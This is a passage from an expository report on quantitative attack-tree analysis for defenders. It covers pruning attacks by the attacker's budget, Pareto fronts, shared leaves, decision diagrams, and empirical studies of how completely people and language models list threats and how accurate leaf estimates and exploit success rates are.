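Deleting whole branches that exceed the attacker's budget, like deleting single leaves, never removes an attack the attacker can afford. This guarantee is weaker, but it is the one a defender needs most. The analyst still has to check the total cost of each remaining scenario, because some may exceed the budget.

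Even this guarantee fails with other limits. If an analyst looking for attacks that do at least $1,000 of damage deletes every step that does less, the analyst will miss an attack with two steps that do $600 each.

### The attack that costs $100 and needs skill 1

The conditions apply to one value at a time. In the original payroll tree, software that calculates cost and skill separately shows "$100, skill 1" at the top, although these values come from different scenarios, the office break-in and the bribe.

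An analyst who compares these two figures with the remote attacker's $400 and skill level of 4 will conclude that the payroll file is in danger, although this attacker can't carry out any of the four scenarios. This error overstates what attackers can do, so it wastes money but doesn't hide an attack.

Carrying a list of pairs up the tree instead of two separate numbers solves this problem. One attack dominates another if it is at least as good for the attacker in every respect and better in at least one. The attacks that no other attack dominates form the Pareto front. For cost and skill, the payroll tree's front contains three attacks: $100 with skill 9, $500 with skill 3, and $20,000 with skill 1. The unpublished software flaw, at $100,000 with skill 4, is not on the front because phishing plus the second factor is both cheaper and easier.

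The software builds the front from the bottom up, starting with one pair of cost and skill at each leaf. At an OR node, it pools the children's lists and deletes the dominated pairs. At an AND node, it combines every pair from one child with every pair from the other, adding the costs and taking the higher skill, then deletes the dominated pairs.

Suppose finding the leaked password takes skill 4. The password node then has two pairs, $50 with skill 4 and $200 with skill 2. Combining each with the second factor, which costs $300 and needs skill 3, gives $350 with skill 4 and $500 with skill 3. Neither dominates the other, so both go up to the next node.

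*Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) proves that such lists of pairs form a value domain that meets the conditions, so the same algorithms work for them. The analyst can calculate the front once and compare it with any number of attacker profiles. An attacker has a feasible attack exactly when at least one entry on the front is within all the profile's limits.

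However, the front describes only the current system. If the payroll company fixes the second factor, phishing no longer dominates the software flaw. An attacker with $150,000 and skill 4 who refuses to be noticed can't use the bribe but can still buy the flaw. The analyst therefore has to recalculate the front after every change to the defences, and shouldn't delete dominated attacks from the tree itself.

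### One badge for two doors

The shortcut also assumes that no leaf appears in two places. Suppose an attacker must get into an office and the backup room inside it. A $300 forged badge opens both doors. The attacker can instead pick the office lock for $350 and bribe the backup room's guard for $500.

The shortcut selects the $300 badge as the cheapest option at each door, then adds the two costs at the AND node to get $600. The analyst therefore rules out an attacker with $400, who could buy one badge and walk through both doors. This error is more dangerous than the separate minima because it hides a feasible attack.

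The same sum would be right if the attacker had to pay twice, for example to bribe the same guard on two nights. In Mauw and Oostdijk's definition, a step can occur several times in one attack and counts each time. The analyst has to decide whether a step is reusable and, if it is, draw it as one leaf with two parents. The diagram is then not strictly a tree, although most authors still call it one.

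Counting a shared step twice doesn't change the skill an attack requires. If forging the badge needs skill 3, the higher of 3 and 3 is still 3. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that the shortcut remains correct with shared leaves if combining a value with itself leaves it unchanged and extra steps never improve an attack. Minimum skill and minimum time for parallel steps meet both conditions, but cost and probability don't.

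For these, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues use a binary decision diagram, which turns the tree into a series of yes-or-no questions about the leaves. Each leaf comes up at most once on any path through the diagram, so the attacker can't pay for it twice. For the two doors, the calculation goes like this:

1. Does the attacker forge the badge? If so, both doors open and the attack succeeds for $300.
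2. If not, does the attacker pick the office lock? Without the lock the attack fails, which counts as an infinite cost. With it, the attacker pays $350 and continues.
3. Does the attacker bribe the guard? If not, the attack fails. If so, it succeeds for another $500, or $850 in total.
4. The cheaper of $300 and $850 is $300.

The software does this by working backwards from the end of the diagram, where success has a cost of 0 and failure a cost of infinity. At each question, it adds the cost of the leaf to the value of the "yes" branch, compares the total with the value of the "no" branch, and keeps the smaller. Where two paths lead to the same remaining questions, the diagram merges them, so the software calculates that part only once.

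An analyst can also use the diagram to find the next-cheapest attacks. Each path to success is an attack, and the path's length is the attack's cost, so a standard algorithm for finding the shortest routes on a map can list as many of the cheapest attacks as the analyst wants. In this example the two cheapest cost $300 and $850, so a badge nobody can forge would raise the attacker's minimum cost by $550.

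### How hard the calculation can get

A decision diagram may have exponentially many nodes, depending on the tree and the order of the questions, and finding the best order is also hard. A better algorithm is unlikely to avoid this difficulty entirely, because Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that finding the smallest successful attack in a tree with shared parts is NP-hard. A method that did this quickly for every such tree would also quickly solve a large class of difficult problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

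In practice, the diagrams are often small. If part of the tree connects to the rest only through its top node, the software can also calculate that part separately and replace it with a single leaf. The paper leaves open the case of trees in which some leaves are shared and some steps must also happen in a fixed order.

When the analysis includes damage as well as cost, the problem is hard even without shared leaves. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga prove that deciding whether an attacker can do at least a given amount of damage within a budget is NP-complete, even for a tree with only a goal and a single row of leaves. The attacker's problem contains the knapsack problem, in which someone chooses items of different weights and values for a bag with a weight limit.

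Damage is hard to analyze because it can occur at any node, including in attacks that never reach the goal. In one example, an attacker wants to stop production at a factory. A cyberattack costs 1 unit and does $200,000 of damage. Forcing a door costs 2 and does $10,000 of damage. Placing a bomb costs 3 and does no damage unless the attacker has also forced the door. Forcing the door and placing the bomb destroys the production robot and stops production, for a total cost of 5 and damage of $310,000.

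An algorithm that deletes dominated attacks too early will discard the step of placing the bomb, because that step alone costs more than doing nothing and achieves no more. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga therefore record a third value for each partial attack: whether it achieves the node's goal. A more expensive partial attack stays on the list if it achieves something that may matter higher up the tree.

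The Pareto front can become too large to manage. If the leaves cost 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each does as much damage as it costs, every combination of leaves is on the front. Twenty such leaves produce more than a million entries, and each further leaf doubles the number.

Real trees are often easier to analyze. The same researchers tested a published 22-leaf tree of attacks on a sensor network that tracks giant pandas in a nature reserve. Checking all of its roughly four million combinations took 34 hours. Their bottom-up method found the same front in 0.044 seconds, and only a few of the combinations were on it. For trees with shared leaves, they translate the problem into integer linear programming, a standard form that fast commercial software can solve. This took 0.438 seconds on the panda tree.

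The hardness result therefore means that nobody can promise in advance that the software will finish on a large tree, though it may. A budget helps because the software can drop any partial attack that already exceeds it. A minimum amount of damage doesn't help in the same way, because a partial attack that has done little damage may do much more higher up the tree.

### Trees with defences

Attack-defence trees add the defender's actions to the diagram. A firewall, for example, is a defence node attached to the attack it blocks, and an attack on the firewall can be attached to that node.

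*Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer, 2012) uses "pruning" to mean removing branches that a defence blocks, whatever the attacker's budget. In its example of an attack on a server, an insider needs a network connection for €100 and a colleague's login for €200, a thief can steal the machine for €400, and a firewall stops outsiders. After the outsider branch is pruned, the cheapest attack is the insider's, which costs €300.

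Pruning the branch that the firewall blocks treats the firewall as perfect. In their probability calculation for the same tree, Kordy and colleagues give every action, including the firewall, a 0.4 chance of success. The outsider then succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and the insider with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so pruning removed a branch that is more likely to succeed than one it kept. An analyst should remove a blocked branch only if the defence is close to certain to work.

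Kordy and colleagues also found that people often ask ambiguous questions about these trees. For example, "What are the costs?" leaves open whose costs are meant, whether to calculate the minimum or the average, and whether the attacker can reuse tools. Each of these choices changes the operations in the value domain.

Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025), in *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)*, assign costs to defences as well as to the attacker's steps, whereas most earlier work on attack-defence trees covered only the attacker's costs. For each possible defence budget, they calculate how expensive the defender can make the cheapest remaining attack. They assume that the attacker sees the defences before choosing an attack, so their decision diagrams branch on all the defences before any of the attacker's steps.

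Copae and colleagues tried this on a published tree about stealing money from a bank account, either at a cash machine or through online banking. One phishing attack yields both the username and the password, so phishing is a shared leaf. They analysed the tree twice, once with a decision diagram and once as if the attacker had to phish separately for the username and the password. The costs have no unit, and Copae and colleagues chose the defence costs themselves.

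| Defender spends | Attacker's cost, phishing counted twice | Attacker's cost, phishing counted once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 80 |
| 20 | 90 | 90 |
| 30 | 150 | 90 |
| 50 | 165 | 140 |

With both defences in place, an attacker with a budget of 150 appears harmless in the first calculation but can afford the attack in the second. The double count also leads the defender to buy the wrong defence. It makes the cash machine look like the cheapest target, so a defender with 30 to spend would buy a keypad cover and expect the attacker's cost to rise to 150. The cheapest target is actually online banking, and the keypad cover leaves the cost of attacking it at 80. Text-message codes for online banking would cost the defender only 20 and raise the attacker's cost to 90.

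Copae and colleagues also timed their methods on random trees. For strict trees with 300 to 325 nodes, the bottom-up calculation took about a thousandth of a second and the decision diagrams took roughly 1,000 seconds. Checking every combination took up to 10,000 seconds on some trees with fewer than 50 nodes. It makes sense to use the bottom-up calculation when no leaf is shared, and the slower decision diagrams otherwise.

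### Attackers who expect a profit

An attack within an attacker's budget may still not be worth carrying out. Buldas, Laud and colleagues (2006), in *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, assume that an attacker acts only if the expected profit is positive. The profit is the expected gain minus the cost of the attack and the expected penalty.

Suppose the payroll file is worth $3,000 to the criminal group, and phishing plus the second factor costs $500 and works with probability 0.4. The expected gain is $1,200. If there is also a 5% chance of a $20,000 fine, the expected penalty is $1,000. The group can easily afford the attack, but it would lose $300 on average and so has no financial reason to try it.

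In this model, the attacker picks only the most profitable child at each OR node, and the analyst can calculate from the leaves upwards. But an attacker might make more profit by trying several children. If two ways into a system each cost $100 and independently succeed half the time, and both lead to the same $1,000 prize, one attempt brings an expected profit of $400. Paying for both raises the chance of success to 75% and the expected profit to $550.

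In *Computing Exact Outcomes of Multi-Parameter Attack Trees* (2008), Jürgenson and Willemson consider every set of steps that achieves the attacker's goal. They prove that the expected profit calculated this way is always at least as high as in the earlier model. Someone using the earlier model could therefore rule out a profitable attack, but the exact calculation takes exponential time.

A limited budget further complicates the analysis, because an attacker who fails at one step may not have enough money left to try again. Lenin and Buldas (2014), in *Limiting Adversarial Budget in Quantitative Security Assessment*, found that even trees with one or two leaves became complex to analyse. The results were reliable only if the attacker's reward was estimated more precisely than experts probably can. Lenin and Buldas preferred a simpler model in which the attacker may repeat failed steps without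 limit. This model overestimates the attacker's profit, so if the attacker would lose money in the model, a real one would too.

That is a cautious reason to discard an attack, but like Schneier's $100,000 cut-off for the safe, it applies only to attackers who want money.

### Uncertain prices and missing branches

The guarantees allow for some uncertainty about the leaf values. If the analyst knows only a range for each price, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues run the calculation twice, once with all the lowest prices and once with all the highest. Raising the price of a step never makes the cheapest attack cheaper, so the true minimum cost must be between the two results if each true price is within its range.

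Pruning depends on the lower result. If phishing plus the second factor may cost from $350 to $650, the analyst should keep the scenario for an attacker with $400 but can discard it for one with $300.

Cost ranges don't account for a step that the analyst forgot. The direction of the resulting error depends on where the step belongs. If it is an alternative under an OR node, the true minimum cost can only be the same or lower. In the payroll tree, an analyst who overlooks the leaked password calculates that defeating both login checks costs at least $500, when the true minimum is $350. The analyst then wrongly excludes the remote attacker, who has $400 and enough skill for both steps. If the forgotten step is a requirement under an AND node, such as a company laptop that the attacker would also need, the true cost is the same or higher, and the company merely spends too much on defence. When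 review time is limited, it is therefore safer to look for missing alternatives before missing requirements.

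## Experiments on how many threats people find

Pruning can't restore an attack that the analyst forgot to list, so its safety depends on how complete the list is. Researchers have run several experiments on how many threats people find, mostly with students and mostly with STRIDE.

### What the STRIDE teams overlooked

Scandariato and colleagues asked 57 final-year master's students in computer science to analyse a digital publishing system, which newspapers would use to produce online editions and sell advertising. In the first two years of the study, 41 students worked in ten teams. They attended three lectures of two and a half hours each, started the analysis in a four-hour lab session, and had about ten days to finish it at home. The students received more training than most practitioners at Microsoft.

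Two experts decided which threats in Microsoft's catalogue of threat trees applied to the system. They then marked the teams' reports independently and disagreed about fewer than 4% of the 260 threats. From these marks they calculated precision, the share of a team's reported threats that were correct, and recall, the share of the threats on the reference list that the team found. Precision averaged 0.81, but recall averaged 0.36. The average team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and overlooked 39.

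Most teams did worse than the average recall suggests. One team found 53 threats and missed only 2, which raised the average considerably. Eight of the other nine missed between 38 and 52, and the median recall was about 0.26. The exceptional team's result is hard to learn much from because that team had the smallest diagram and reported the most incorrect threats. Teams that spent more time did not find more correct threats.

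The students were mostly unaware of how much they had missed. They rated the four steps of STRIDE as easy or of normal difficulty, and Scandariato and colleagues got the same impression from discussing the results with the students at the final exams. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more threats. An analyst's confidence that a list of threats is complete is therefore poor evidence that it is complete.

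In the third year, 16 students in four teams analysed a version of the system to which they had added login and access controls.

| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 41 in 10 teams | 16 in 4 teams |
| Average number of elements in the diagram | 14.3 | 47.25 |
| Average hours per team | 25.1 | 73.75 |
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Recall | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Correct threats per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |

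The hourly figure for the first two years excludes the time teams spent writing up their threats. Including that time lowers the figure to 0.9. The third-year results suggest that low recall wasn't limited to a system without any protection, but four teams are too few for a firm conclusion, and only one expert marked their reports. The drop in correct threats per hour was not statistically significant.

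Teams overlooked denial of service more than any other type of threat. In the first two years, they missed almost three such threats for each one they found. The threat trees contain 20 leaves for this type and 16 for information disclosure, where teams also missed many threats. Scandariato and colleagues found no particular threat that teams kept forgetting, and suspected that the number of threats had overwhelmed the teams. If so, a longer checklist might not help much.

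### Measured against a catalogue

The experts counted every applicable leaf in the catalogue equally, whether a teenager or only a government could carry out the attack. A recall of 0.36 therefore does not mean that the students missed 64% of the attacks that real intruders would try. A team with low recall might have found all the attacks within a realistic attacker's means, or none of them.

The experts accepted a threat as correct only if it matched a leaf in one of the catalogue's threat trees, so a team that thought of something new, like Shostack's liquid nitrogen, would have received no credit for it. The students had the catalogue in front of them while they worked, so the study measured how thoroughly they applied a checklist. People may do worse at finding attacks that no checklist contains.

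Lists made by experts have gaps too. Meland, Bernsmed and colleagues compared students with experts in an experiment with bow-tie diagrams, which show an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. The students identified most of the experts' threats and some that the experts had not listed. This is a reason not to dismiss the STRIDE results merely because the participants were students.

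The criminal group in the payroll example can carry out two of the four scenarios. If an analyst with such a recall had a 0.36 chance of listing each scenario, independently of the others, the list would contain both of the group's attacks only 13% of the time and neither of them 41% of the time. With neither attack listed, the analyst would conclude after pruning that the group posed no threat. Few analysts would miss phishing because it is so well known, but the same arithmetic applies to less familiar attacks.

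These figures support Schneier's advice to pass the tree to colleagues. Under the same assumptions, two analysts working separately would together list 59% of the attacks, and three would list 74%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because people tend to overlook the same things, as the teams did with denial of service.

### Whether attack trees help

Scandariato and colleagues had no comparison group without STRIDE, so their recall figures don't show whether the method helped. They noticed an improvement in the third year, when the teams wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, every team assumed that users would log in somehow. Afterwards, the teams required passwords that were hard to guess, encrypted transmission of login details and sessions that expire. But by then the teams had also spent many more hours thinking about the system.

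Opdahl and Sindre (2009) compared attack trees with misuse cases, which describe how someone could abuse each function of a system, in an experiment with 63 students. The students tended to find more threats with attack trees. *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* (2014) reports the same result for practitioners who did the tasks at their own workplaces. However, misuse cases drew more attention to threats from earlier stages of a system's development, so an analyst who uses only attack trees may miss some of these.

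People who find more threats do not necessarily find more correct ones. Scandariato and colleagues point out that Opdahl and Sindre did not assess whether the students' threats were correct or relevant. This could matter a great deal, because in some experiments more than half of what students report is wrong.

In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), Mbaka and Tuma asked 45 master's students in 22 teams, nearly all of them pairs, to analyse a home monitoring system in about two hours. Half of the students examined each element of the system's diagram separately, and the others examined interactions, such as a command that one device sends to another. Average precision was 0.40 for elements and 0.43 for interactions. Teams found between five and six correct threats on average, and two teams found none. Another team reported 70 threats, but Mbaka and Tuma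 counted 63 of them as incorrect because they rejected any threat without a proper description.

Their statistical tests showed neither that the two variants differed nor that they were equivalent. In the original experiment, which gave 110 students in larger teams about four hours, precision was higher, at 0.62 for elements and 0.58 for interactions. Mbaka and Tuma did not measure recall, the figure that matters most for pruning. They report that recall in the original experiment differed significantly between the variants, but Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) write in *Finding Security Threats That Matter* that it did not.

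Mbaka and Tuma also mention an experiment in which Labunets and others found that a visual method helped people identify threats better than a textual one. When Labunets and others repeated the experiment, the two methods produced threats of equivalent quality. The advantage of attack trees over misuse cases has been more consistent so far, since it appeared with both students and practitioners.

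More detailed instructions may help people draw larger trees. *A Manual for Attack Trees* (Sonderen, 2019) presents a manual that divides a tree into layers and suggests ways to split each goal, for example into physical and digital attacks. In Sonderen's first test, 12 people had 20 minutes to plan the theft of a fridge from the kitchen of a university sports building. The six who had the full manual drew trees with about twice as many nodes as the six who had only a basic explanation.

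In the second test, 22 people each drew one tree with the basic explanation and then another with the full manual. The second trees had 61% more nodes, and other participants preferred them in 96 of 124 votes. However, everybody used the basic explanation first, so they had already thought about the target when they started the second tree. Sonderen also counted nodes without checking whether the attacks would work. People following a manual that recommends more layers will draw more intermediate nodes even if they think of no new attacks.

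People can also miss attacks that the tree already contains. Gerritse (2026), in *From Attack Trees to Attack Graphs*, presented finished models to 36 people, either as attack trees with defences or as attack graphs, which use arrows for the attacker's actions and nodes for the resulting system states. The most complex example had two valid attacks. Only 3 of the 18 people who saw the tree first identified both, compared with 10 of the 18 who saw the graph first. A difference at least this large would occur by chance less than 4% of the time.

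Even so, 29 of the 36 participants preferred trees overall. Gerritse's models were small, and most participants had a background in IT. Someone who prunes a larger tree by eye could easily overlook a scenario that is within the attacker's budget. Software that lists the scenarios avoids this mistake.

### Trees written by language models

Language models can draw attack trees much faster than people, so they might make long lists and repeated checks practical. *ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon that reads a program's source code, lists threats and builds an attack tree for each. On seven sample applications, it produced an average of 12 threats and 240 attack steps per application.

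Other language models scored the results from 0 to 1, and human experts reviewed them. The threats, trees and suggested defences scored between 0.63 and 0.68. The system was much worse at matching attack steps to entries in public catalogues of attackers' techniques, and only 29% of its matches were defensible. Given a single request, the same model made defensible matches 63% of the time and produced threats and trees of at least equal quality, though the full system's coverage was broader.

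A tree with 240 plausible steps can score well on quality and still have low recall, because it may lack the step that an attacker uses. Leo and colleagues require experts to review the trees before anyone relies on them. They also report that when Bhatia and others tested in 2025 whether language models could identify threats to real cloud systems, the results varied substantially with how they prompted the models.

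Scores also depend on the scoring method. *CVE2AP* (2026) describes a program that turns descriptions of known software flaws into sequences of attack steps, written so that another program can check whether they reach the goal. Up to 78.6% of the sequences passed this check. Their content scored 53.8% when Leo and colleagues measured its similarity to a reference, but 93.1% when a language model judged it in the role of an expert. Because such judges tend to be lenient, the researchers added a second check that could only lower the scores.

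Other tests have used human work as the standard. The program in *SynAT* (2026) builds attack trees from online discussions, and its trees were closer to the reference trees than those of competing programs. This shows that it can extract attacks people have described, but it can't find attacks that the discussions don't mention.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2026) compares attack graphs drawn by several language models with one drawn by a human expert for the same security exercise. For one website, the expert's graph had nine nodes and the models' graphs had between four and eight. GPT-4o's graph was too simple, while Claude Sonnet 4's included all the essential information and some of the failed attempts. Newer models have since replaced both. The graphs recorded an attack that had already taken place, which is easier than predicting every way into a new system.

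To test whether models list enough attacks for safe pruning, researchers would have to give them systems with known but unpublished weaknesses and count how many the models find. Published weaknesses are less suitable because a model may have learned about them in training.

### Filtering before or after listing

STRIDE analysts usually list threats first and rank them afterwards, so they spend time on many that they later discard. Tuma and colleagues compared this approach with eSTRIDE, a variant in which the team first decides what most needs protection. For a truck's software, the most important requirement might be that nobody alters it. The team then follows the software through the system and looks only for threats to that requirement, so it can skip information disclosure and denial of service.

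The 2019 study took place at a truck manufacturer, where seven people with security or engineering experience analysed a mobile app that updates a truck's software. Three used ordinary STRIDE and four used eSTRIDE. In the longer 2021 version of *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues added two teams of three at a company that develops self-driving technology. These participants had little security training and analysed a system for testing driving software.

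| | Trucks, STRIDE | Trucks, eSTRIDE | Self-driving, STRIDE | Self-driving, eSTRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority threats | 4 | 8 | 6 | 15 |
| Medium-priority threats | 2 | 1 | 22 | 10 |
| Low-priority threats | 6 | 4 | 12 | 7 |
| All correct threats | 12 | 13 | 40 | 32 |
| Time spent | 3 h 50 min | 5 h 10 min | 7 h | 5 h 45 min |
| Correct threats per hour | 3 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

At both companies, the eSTRIDE team found at least twice as many high-priority threats as the STRIDE team, while the number of correct threats per hour was about the same. At the truck manufacturer, however, the eSTRIDE team had an extra member and worked longer. The two teams there found high-priority threats at almost the same rate, 0.39 per person-hour with eSTRIDE and 0.35 with STRIDE. The result from the self-driving company is better evidence, because the teams were the same size and the eSTRIDE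 team needed less time.

A comparison of four teams can show that early filtering doesn't always make a team miss its most important threats, but not how often it does. It also can't separate the effect of the method from that of the people who used it. A team may do well because its members work well together, and the eSTRIDE participants may have tried harder if they realised they were testing something new. Some of the researchers had invented eSTRIDE, and the first author judged which threats were correct, though she discussed doubtful cases with experts from the companies.

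Comparing the two lists at each company better shows what filtering can miss. At the truck manufacturer, the eSTRIDE list lacked six correct threats from the STRIDE list, none of them high-priority. At the self-driving company, it lacked 26, including two of the STRIDE team's six high-priority threats. The STRIDE teams missed more high-priority threats, finding only 4 of the 8 on one eSTRIDE list and 4 of the 15 on the other.

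These overlaps also give a rough estimate of recall without a catalogue. Each team found between 35% and 50% of the correct threats on the other team's list. Early filtering explains some of the missed threats, but the STRIDE teams, which did not filter early, found fewer than half of the threats on the eSTRIDE lists. Their results are not far from the students' average recall of 0.36, although the truck manufacturer's teams included security experts.

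The eSTRIDE team at the truck manufacturer also did something close to pruning. It considered three of the six threats missing from its list but dismissed them as infeasible, although the researchers counted them as correct. One was medium priority and two were low. It remains unclear who was right, because there were only three cases and no actual attacks on the system.

Teams can also make mistakes when they rank threats after listing them. The STRIDE team at the truck manufacturer gave 73% of its threats the same priority as the researchers did, but it rated another 20% too low, mostly as medium when the researchers considered them high. If it had kept only the threats it rated high, it would have discarded some important ones. The STRIDE team at the self-driving company agreed with the researchers on only 32% of its threats, but it usually erred by rating threats too high.

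eSTRIDE filters by what the defender values, whereas pruning filters by what the attacker can do. None of these experiments tested pruning to an attacker's budget and skill. For such a test, analysts could list attacks on a system, prune them for an attacker with, say, $5,000 and average skills, and then let hired testers with the same limits try to break in. For each successful attack, the researchers would check whether the analysts had failed to list it or had listed it and then pruned it. In the first case the analysts would need a better list, and in the second they would need better leaf values or a more accurate attacker profile.

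## Whether leaf values match real prices and attacks

An analyst can list every attack on a system and still prune the wrong ones if the leaf values are wrong. One check is to have two people estimate the values separately. If their estimates differ, at least one is wrong, but both may be wrong even if they agree. A harder test is to compare the estimates with what attacks cost in practice and how often they succeed.

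### Rating attacks on a warehouse

For *Attribute Decoration of Attack-Defense Trees* (2012), Bagnato, Kordy and colleagues built a tree of attacks on a warehouse that tracks its goods with RFID tags, which a reader identifies by radio. The attacker wants to stop the tracking, for example by removing tags, jamming the signal or disabling the computers behind the readers. Schweitzer's thesis, *Attack–Defense Trees* (2013), gives the full data.

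The tree had 59 attack nodes and 20 defence nodes. Two people played the attacker and rated the attacks, and two others played the defender and rated the defences. They rated nine attributes, including cost, difficulty, time, detectability and probability of success, on scales of two to five levels. Each person worked alone and gave every rating a confidence score from 1 to 5.

The four raters left 436 ratings blank. Schweitzer gives this as 15.3%, which is correct only if all four were supposed to rate every node. With two people per node, 31% of the 1,422 ratings were missing. The group dropped several of the nine attributes for lack of data and kept cost, difficulty and time, which required 237 pairs of ratings. The two answers were the same or one level apart in 188 pairs and further apart in 17. The other 32 pairs lacked at least one answer.

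This is better than guessing. Only 8% of the complete pairs in the warehouse study were more than one level apart, compared with the 22% expected if two people chose at random from three levels. But a difference of one level can determine whether an attack survives pruning. "Cheap" meant that any attacker could afford the step without hesitation, and the next level, "average", meant that the price would deter most attackers without a steady income.

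The two defenders disagreed most about barbed wire. One rated it expensive, difficult and slow to install, and the other rated it cheap, trivial and quick. Both gave their cost rating a confidence of 4 out of 5, although anybody can get a quotation for barbed wire. They settled on "average".

When the answers were close, the group averaged them, weighted by confidence. For example, one attacker rated entering through the gate as trivial (level 1, confidence 5) and the other as moderate (level 2, confidence 4), giving (1 × 5 + 2 × 4) / 9 = 1.44, which rounds to trivial. Always taking the lower level would be safer for pruning, because an average can round up, and the analyst may then exclude an attack that one rater considered easy enough for the attacker.

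Schweitzer later repeated the exercise with ten master's students, who rated 57 nodes for cost, difficulty and time. The variance of their ratings averaged 0.33 for cost and 0.46 for time. Random answers on a three-level scale would have a variance of about 0.66, so the students agreed only partly. There was some sign that they agreed more where they felt more confident, but Schweitzer wants further experiments before relying on this.

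Part of the problem was the scale. Schweitzer remarks that a high cost is different for a student and a millionaire, so he recommends absolute scales. A level defined by who can afford the step also assumes a particular attacker, so the analyst can't reuse it with a different attacker profile. Levels can't be added up either. At AND nodes, the group took the highest cost level among the required steps, assuming that several cheap steps are still cheap together, but their total may exceed the attacker's budget.

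The final results depended on very few of these ratings. Disabling the computers behind the readers was the cheapest and easiest attack in the tree, and disabling a tag was the fastest. The group had examined these two leaves least and had not broken either into smaller steps, despite all its work on fences, cameras and sniffer dogs.

The group also calculated the attacker's costs as if the warehouse had every defence in the tree. Schweitzer calls this a safe solution, because the calculated cost is never lower than the true one and the attack it identifies works against all the defences. But it is unsafe for pruning, because a warehouse without guards or extra cameras may be cheaper to attack than calculated, and the analyst would then exclude attackers who could afford it.

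### The chance of being noticed

There is much less evidence on detectability than on cost. In the warehouse study, none of the 59 attack nodes received a detectability rating from both attackers, so nobody could check whether the attackers agreed. Fourteen defence nodes did receive two ratings, but those ratings were about whether an attacker would notice the defence. The two defenders disagreed about all four defences in the thesis's sample of the data. For example, one thought barbed wire would be easy for an attacker to notice, and the other thought it would be difficult.

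Even if everyone agreed on it, a rating such as "possible" would be hard to use, because the chance that someone notices an attack depends on the defender's staff and equipment as well as on the step itself, and it changes when the attacker has to try several times. An analyst who prunes an attack only because it seems too conspicuous is relying on the least tested value in the tree.

### Severity scores

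Microsoft's DREAD ratings had a similar weakness. Scales such as discoverability, which rates how easily an attacker would find the flaw, relied so much on the scorer's judgement that two people could reach very different totals for the same threat, and Microsoft eventually abandoned the ratings. Averaging the five scores partly hides such a disagreement. If one person scores discoverability as 2 and another scores it as 9, and they agree on everything else, their averages differ by only 1.4.

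CVSS, the public system for rating software flaws, has more detailed rules and far more users. Many researchers convert its scores into probabilities for their models. But Holm and Rodhe report in *A Model for Predicting the Likelihood of Successful Exploitation* (2020) that it is largely unknown whether the scores are valid or reliable. They also report that experts consider it a major omission that CVSS does not properly address how reliably an attack on the flaw works.

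Holm and others recorded 34 successful break-ins at an international defence exercise with more than 100 participants. They found no strong correlation between the time each break-in took and several measures of the system's weakness based on CVSS scores. If higher scores don't mean faster break-ins, an analyst can't estimate the time or effort for a leaf from the CVSS score alone.

### Expert estimates and real break-ins

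For *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks* (2012), Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt asked experts how likely certain attacks were to succeed, because there were no measurements. The attacks let someone run their own program on another person's computer over a network. Analysts also fill in most leaves by asking experts, so it matters whether the experts are right.

In *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks*, Holm, Sommestad and colleagues checked such judgements against attacks carried out during a defence exercise. Fifteen security experts from the exercise estimated how three conditions affected an attacker's chances. They thought that access to the target mattered most, that a known way of exploiting a severe flaw mattered more than one for a moderate flaw, and that a common memory protection made no significant difference. Their estimates were "fairly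 inaccurate" when compared with the observed attacks. The researchers found that giving more weight to the more expert respondents would probably improve the predictions.

Estimates from fifteen experts at one exercise can't show how good expert estimates are in general, but their task was easier than rating most leaves. The exercise fixed the other conditions that might have affected the attacks, and the experts knew the environment. Someone pricing a bribe or a burglary for an attack tree usually has much less information.

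Later experiments measured success directly. An exploit is a program that uses a particular flaw to take control of a computer, and a free collection called Metasploit contains hundreds of them. For *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts* (2017), Holm and Sommestad scanned computers for known flaws and tried the matching exploits. Only 8 of 1,223 attempts succeeded, all with the same exploit. Holm and Sommestad concluded that attacks on servers were still too complicated for novices who can't adapt their tools.

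Holm and Rodhe extended the test to 1,179 machines and to attacks that need the victim's help, such as opening a file or visiting a website. Before each attempt, their software restored the machine to the state in which the scanner had found the flaw and checked that the attacking computer could reach it. Where necessary, it also logged in as the victim and made the required clicks. Even so, only 185 of 5,839 attempts (3.2%) succeeded.

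Success rates for individual exploits varied widely around the average. Of the 194 that Holm and Rodhe tried, 37 worked at least once. An exploit for a Windows flaw from 2008 succeeded in 40 of 53 attempts, and another well-known one, EternalBlue, in 33 of 236. If an analyst entered a cost of $0 and almost no skill whenever a free exploit existed for a flaw in the company's software, those values would have been wrong for most of the exploits in these experiments.

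Holm and Rodhe left most of the exploits' settings at their defaults, as a novice would, and the scanner may have reported some flaws that didn't exist. A skilled attacker would do better, and so would one who kept trying. At a 3.2% success rate per attempt, 100 independent attempts would have a 96% chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts probably aren't independent, since an exploit that fails on one machine often fails on similar ones.

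Holm and Rodhe used data from the experiment to train a computer model to predict which exploits would work on which machines. It was right 98.2% of the time, but a model that always predicts failure would be right at least 96% of the time. Their model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.73 out of 1. This suggests that measurements of the particular machine can replace some of the guesswork for technical leaves, though they don't help with leaves such as bribery, blackmail or burglary.

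### What a SHA-1 collision cost

Computing time has a market price, so researchers can check a forecast of what a cryptographic attack would cost. SHA-1 is a hash function, a formula that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Security software used these fingerprints to confirm that nobody had altered a document or certificate. A collision is a pair of different files with the same fingerprint, which can help a forger pass one off as the other.

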